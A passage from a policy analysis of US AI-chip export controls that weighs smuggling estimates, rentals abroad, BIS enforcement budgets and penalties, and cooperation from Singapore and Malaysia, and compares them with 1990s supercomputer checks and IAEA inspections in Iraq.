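The rule also changes what an auditor should look for. The licence-free buyers include the Emirati defence ministry and armed forces, so the main concern is now whether a Chinese company is using the chips, rather than ordinary military use. Records of customers and amounts are much more useful for checking this than for establishing purpose, but they would have to be nearly complete. If each of the 35,000 chips is counted as a B200, the November 2026 rule requires a licence above about 1% of the total capacity. An audit that accounted for 98% of G42's chips could therefore miss a customer using twice that capacity.

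What the auditor can see will also vary by tenant. When OpenAI serves its own models from the campus, it can see who its customers are and, in many cases, what they ask. G42 can see its own cloud customers' work only if they allow it.

In January 2026 G42 introduced "Digital Embassies", through which foreign governments can keep data and run AI in another country under their own authority. The supporting system, Greenshield, offers them "sovereign controls regardless of where the infrastructure is located", according to AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*. G42 has therefore promised these governments control over their own workloads, while also promising Washington continuous transparency about how its chips are used. It can probably keep both promises if Washington sees only which government is using the chips and how heavily, but it can't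 if Washington also wants to know what the work is for.

G42's and Core42's licence-free status expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it, and according to the Federal Register notice, BIS judges applicants partly on their compliance record. BIS could then require an independent audit and publish the results.

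## Whether leakage defeats the purpose of the controls

With so many chips leaking, it is tempting to conclude that the controls are pointless. The argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of the controls is to limit China's computing power.
2. Leaks supply a large share of that power.
3. Leaked computing power is as useful as power bought openly.
4. Better checks can't close the gap.

Even if all four were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because a leaky control may still leave China with much less than it would buy in an open market. Companies have applied to sell China 3.4 million H200-class chips, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Some applicants probably asked for more than they expected to sell, and Beijing has held back some imports. But Chinese demand still appears to far exceed what smugglers deliver.

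### The share that leaks supply

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly a third of China's total computing power and roughly 3% of the world's. The leakage therefore looks much larger when compared with China's total than with the world's. By the group's numbers, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and the world had about 22 million. Smuggling therefore raised China's share of the world total from about 5% to about 8%.

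| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | 19% | 1% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% | 3% |
| High end | 1.6 million | 57% | 7% |

Smuggled chips' share of China's total is a poor measure of failure because it rises when the controls work. If BIS had blocked every legal import and Chinese factories had made no chips, a single smuggled chip would have been 100% of the total.

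The smuggled chips' share of the world's total can also mislead, because three per cent is about what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. A single Chinese company with all the smuggled chips could have competed with the best American developers, but the chips were split among many buyers.

Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of about a million such chips brings the leaked share to roughly 58% of the computing power available to China. The second premise is right if rentals count as leaks. But most of those rentals were legal until November 2026, so they show a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them.

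### Whether leaked chips are as useful

Chinese developers pay more for smuggled chips. Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $1 billion buys hardware worth $500 million to $670 million at the manufacturer's price. One broker on Epoch AI's list sold about $180 million of hardware for $230 million, a markup of 28%, while another roughly doubled the price. Buyers' willingness to pay these markups is also evidence that the chips work.

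Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's support. Replacing broken chips is probably the smaller problem, since few fail each year and an owner could keep spares. Lacking help from Nvidia's engineers when thousands of chips don't work together properly could be a much bigger problem, but there seem to be no public measurements of how much slower unsupported clusters run.

Cluster size also matters, because a developer needs many connected chips to train a large model in a reasonable time. In reporting from 2024 that Epoch AI collected, one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Training DeepSeek's V3 would have taken almost 13 months with 300 H100s and about two months with 2,000. Small lots are therefore useful for experiments or for running finished models, but poor for training a leading model unless a buyer combines several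 lots.

The largest alleged schemes may not have had this limitation. Super Micro's co-founder allegedly asked a Chinese executive to order 256 servers. At eight chips each, they would hold 2,048 chips, the same number DeepSeek used.

Rented chips have none of these disadvantages. The customer pays the market price, the data centre gets Nvidia's support, and the chips are already connected. The third premise is close to true for rentals and weakest for small smuggled lots. But a renter can lose access to all its chips at once if the provider stops serving it.

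### The report about Moonshot

Moonshot, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation, shows that a few chips might matter a lot if a capable developer gets them. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026 with comparatively limited computing resources. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that month that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of the chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

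In November, people familiar with the matter said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If development time is inversely proportional to computing power, a doubling would mean that overseas chips provide about half of Moonshot's computing power.

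This counts against the view that the controls are pointless. If losing overseas chips would slow Moonshot that much, computing power still limits Chinese developers, and closing a leak can slow them down.

But one report based on unnamed sources is weak evidence. It gives a company's forecast of what would happen if it lost all access, while the November 2026 rule allows licences and doesn't cover smaller rentals. Moonshot also has reasons to give a pessimistic forecast in public, such as to argue for a licence or prepare investors for a late model. And a longer interval between models wouldn't necessarily make the next one worse.

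The same report shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a delay. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed American developers' safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with only 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size, so better engineering may make up for some missing chips.

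The release date of Moonshot's next major model, K4, will be a rough test of the forecast. If Moonshot releases K4 in early 2027, either the forecast was wrong or the company kept some of its overseas chips, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

### What BIS can afford

CyberScoop compared the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case with federal spending on policing export controls, which it put at $122 million for 2025. But Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that $122 million is the budget of BIS's enforcement unit for fiscal 2026, which ends in September 2026. The unit's head, Peters (2026), gives its budget for the year before as $87 million in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. For the whole bureau, figures in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) imply $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant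 funding increase for FY 2027* gives the two later amounts.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |

The comparison with the smuggling case is even more lopsided than CyberScoop suggested, because the enforcement unit also has to police other exports, from drone parts to chip-design software. Kessler said its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The 2027 request would expand the unit from 299 posts to 669. Congress seems willing to pay for much of the increase, since the bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the bureau $414.2 million. But GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, even though its funding roughly doubled between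 2013 and 2024.

The shortage is clearest abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* says officers based abroad did about 88% of the 1,840 end-use checks the agency completed in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. That is about 135 checks per officer, or more than one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. An officer working at that speed has little time to switch on servers and test their chips. The agency doesn't say how many of the checks involved AI chips.

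Kessler said in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and he asked for 65. At the same speed, 65 officials could do nearly 9,000 checks a year, but BIS would probably learn more if they did fewer checks more thoroughly.

Penalties affect how many smugglers the checks need to catch. Peters said that the maximum fine under the 2018 export-control statute is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and that this is too low to deter bad actors. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit equal to a fraction *m* of what the servers cost, and has a probability *p* of having to pay the maximum fine. The expected gain per dollar of servers is

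*m* − 2*p*

With resale markups of 50% to 100%, smuggling remains profitable until the chance of a fine reaches 25% to 50%. Epoch AI's median guess is that only about 25% of smuggled computing power is ever detected, and fewer cases end in a fine. The break-even calculation overstates the incentive for people whom American courts can imprison, and it omits the brokers' fees and shipping costs that come out of the markup. But it understates the incentive for a foreign shell company with no assets, which may never pay the fine.

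So the checks can't stop every leak, and probably couldn't even with the full $450 million. But that isn't enough to establish the fourth premise, because checks also help by making evasion more expensive. The premium on smuggled chips suggests that evasion is already more expensive.

### What host governments do

American checks abroad depend on the consent and help of governments with priorities of their own.

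Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute false statements that break its own laws. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police also began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, and the ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company that June, when BIS made a voluntary check there. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so the two governments investigated it separately for months.

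The ministry, for its part, complains that the US authorities have given Singapore's police "limited information or assistance" about Super Micro. The police got little from the company itself and asked the US authorities repeatedly for help from July 2025. American prosecutors may have been protecting their own case, but Singapore can't prove that a declaration was false without knowing where the servers went.

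On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working with Washington on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (reported by the journalist Wong, 2026, in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The mechanism would be a major improvement if it gave BIS officers a standing right to inspect Singapore warehouses, and a smaller one if it only sped up the exchange of documents.

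Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that the country doesn't require a licence to import them or make data centres say who their end users are. Industry insiders estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The permit rule gives customs officers a reason to stop a suspicious shipment, but smugglers who label servers as computer parts won't apply for a permit.

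Malaysia's trade minister said on 12 November that he couldn't see which law he would use to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, if it had bought chips for its own data centres. Malaysia is considering a law to monitor how data centres operate and use their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). It wants applicants planning to build data centres to disclose the operator, location and number of GPUs. Inspectors could then compare that information with American export records.

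Malaysia moved faster when Washington named companies. BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November. The next day, Malaysia's government said it would advise data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

Cooperation between Singapore and Malaysia also looks patchy. Singapore, which had traced Megaspeed's servers to Malaysia, said on 12 November that it had sought information from the places where the servers went. A day later, Malaysia's prime minister said his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally.

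Malaysia has financial reasons both to cooperate and to be careful. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One banker said no lender would lend to a company under American investigation. Lenders may therefore have more influence over these data centres than a few dozen BIS officers, at least when a company needs credit.

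### Supercomputers in the 1990s and Iraq before 1991

The United States has tried to track exported computers before. In the 1990s, officials visited some supercomputers after delivery, but machines still reached the wrong users. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, obtained Silicon Graphics computers in 1996, and a Sun Microsystems machine sold through Hong Kong ended up at a Chinese military institute in Changsha. In 1997, Congress required a visit to every computer above a certain speed exported to about 50 countries, including China and Russia.

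These visits missed machines in places that refused to admit inspectors. China didn't agree to visits until June 1998, and then only under its own conditions. Even a successful visit confirmed only where a computer was and didn't show what it had been calculating. By the end of the decade, ordinary business servers were reaching the speed limit, and the US government raised it several times.

AI chips raise much the same problems of consent and purpose. The threshold in the November 2026 rule will also cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, so BIS will probably face similar pressure to raise it. Inspectors could visit a supercomputer because it was one large machine, but a chip may be one of 100,000 and its user may be in another country. However, an AI chip can prove its identity over a network, which allows frequent checks without a visit.

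Inspections can miss violations if they check only what the owner has declared, as happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The agency later moved to what Avellar and Grunewald call a state-level approach, which uses a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities. For chips, the equivalent would be to compare inspection reports with trade statistics, power contracts and loans.

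The comparison with nuclear inspections is too pessimistic in two respects. Iraq could produce nuclear material that had never appeared in the inspectors' accounts, but a smuggler can't make an H100, so every chip starts out in its manufacturer's records. Inspectors can also tolerate larger errors with chips. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it has to notice small losses. A few missing servers, however, would barely help anyone train a leading model.

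In another respect, the comparison is too hopeful. After the war, UN inspectors had the right to search anywhere in Iraq, but BIS has no such right in any country where it checks chips.

### Whether tighter checks cost American companies their markets

A different objection is that strict controls and intrusive checks drive buyers to Chinese chips, in part because buyers may fear back doors in American ones. This objection fits badly with the argument from leakage, because Chinese developers have less reason to switch if they can easily get American chips.

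The controls have cost American companies sales. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Washington restricted their export. Washington lifted the restrictions that July, but Beijing then limited imports of the H20. Beijing did much the same with the H200 in 2026, after Washington had relaxed the controls on that chip too. China may have learned from the controls not to depend on American chips, or it may have wanted its own chip industry regardless. Either way, relaxing the controls twice didn't bring the market back, so relaxing the checks probably wouldn't either.

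Chinese developers still want American chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot was seeking more Blackwell chips for K4. Buyers who pay up to double for a smuggled chip evidently don't consider a Chinese one an equal substitute.

Outside China, the early evidence also points to continued demand. The Business Times reports that after the new rule, Asian data centres approached American customers to replace Chinese ones. These operators were looking for new customers for their Nvidia chips rather than buying Chinese chips to keep their old customers. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen only 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. But a few weeks is too short to judge, since data centres choose new suppliers when they build or replace equipment.

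The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for both expanding exports and tightening enforcement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. The advocacy group ARI goes further, arguing in its *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) that strong enforcement makes American companies more competitive. Enforcement could do this by keeping careful sellers from losing orders to careless ones, but it wouldn't help them against a Chinese supplier that faces no American checks. BIS accepts that badly designed controls can do harm. It wrote in its annual report that the AI Diffusion Rule would have "alienated American partners and allies".

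Delay may be a bigger deterrent than the checks themselves. A location check would add little to the cost of a chip, but a Malaysian cloud company that has to wait for a licence can't serve customers in the meantime. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and approvals for AI chips have taken longer. More licensing staff would help, but Kessler asked for an extra $179 million for the enforcement unit and only $11.7 million for engineers and technical experts in the unit that handles licences.
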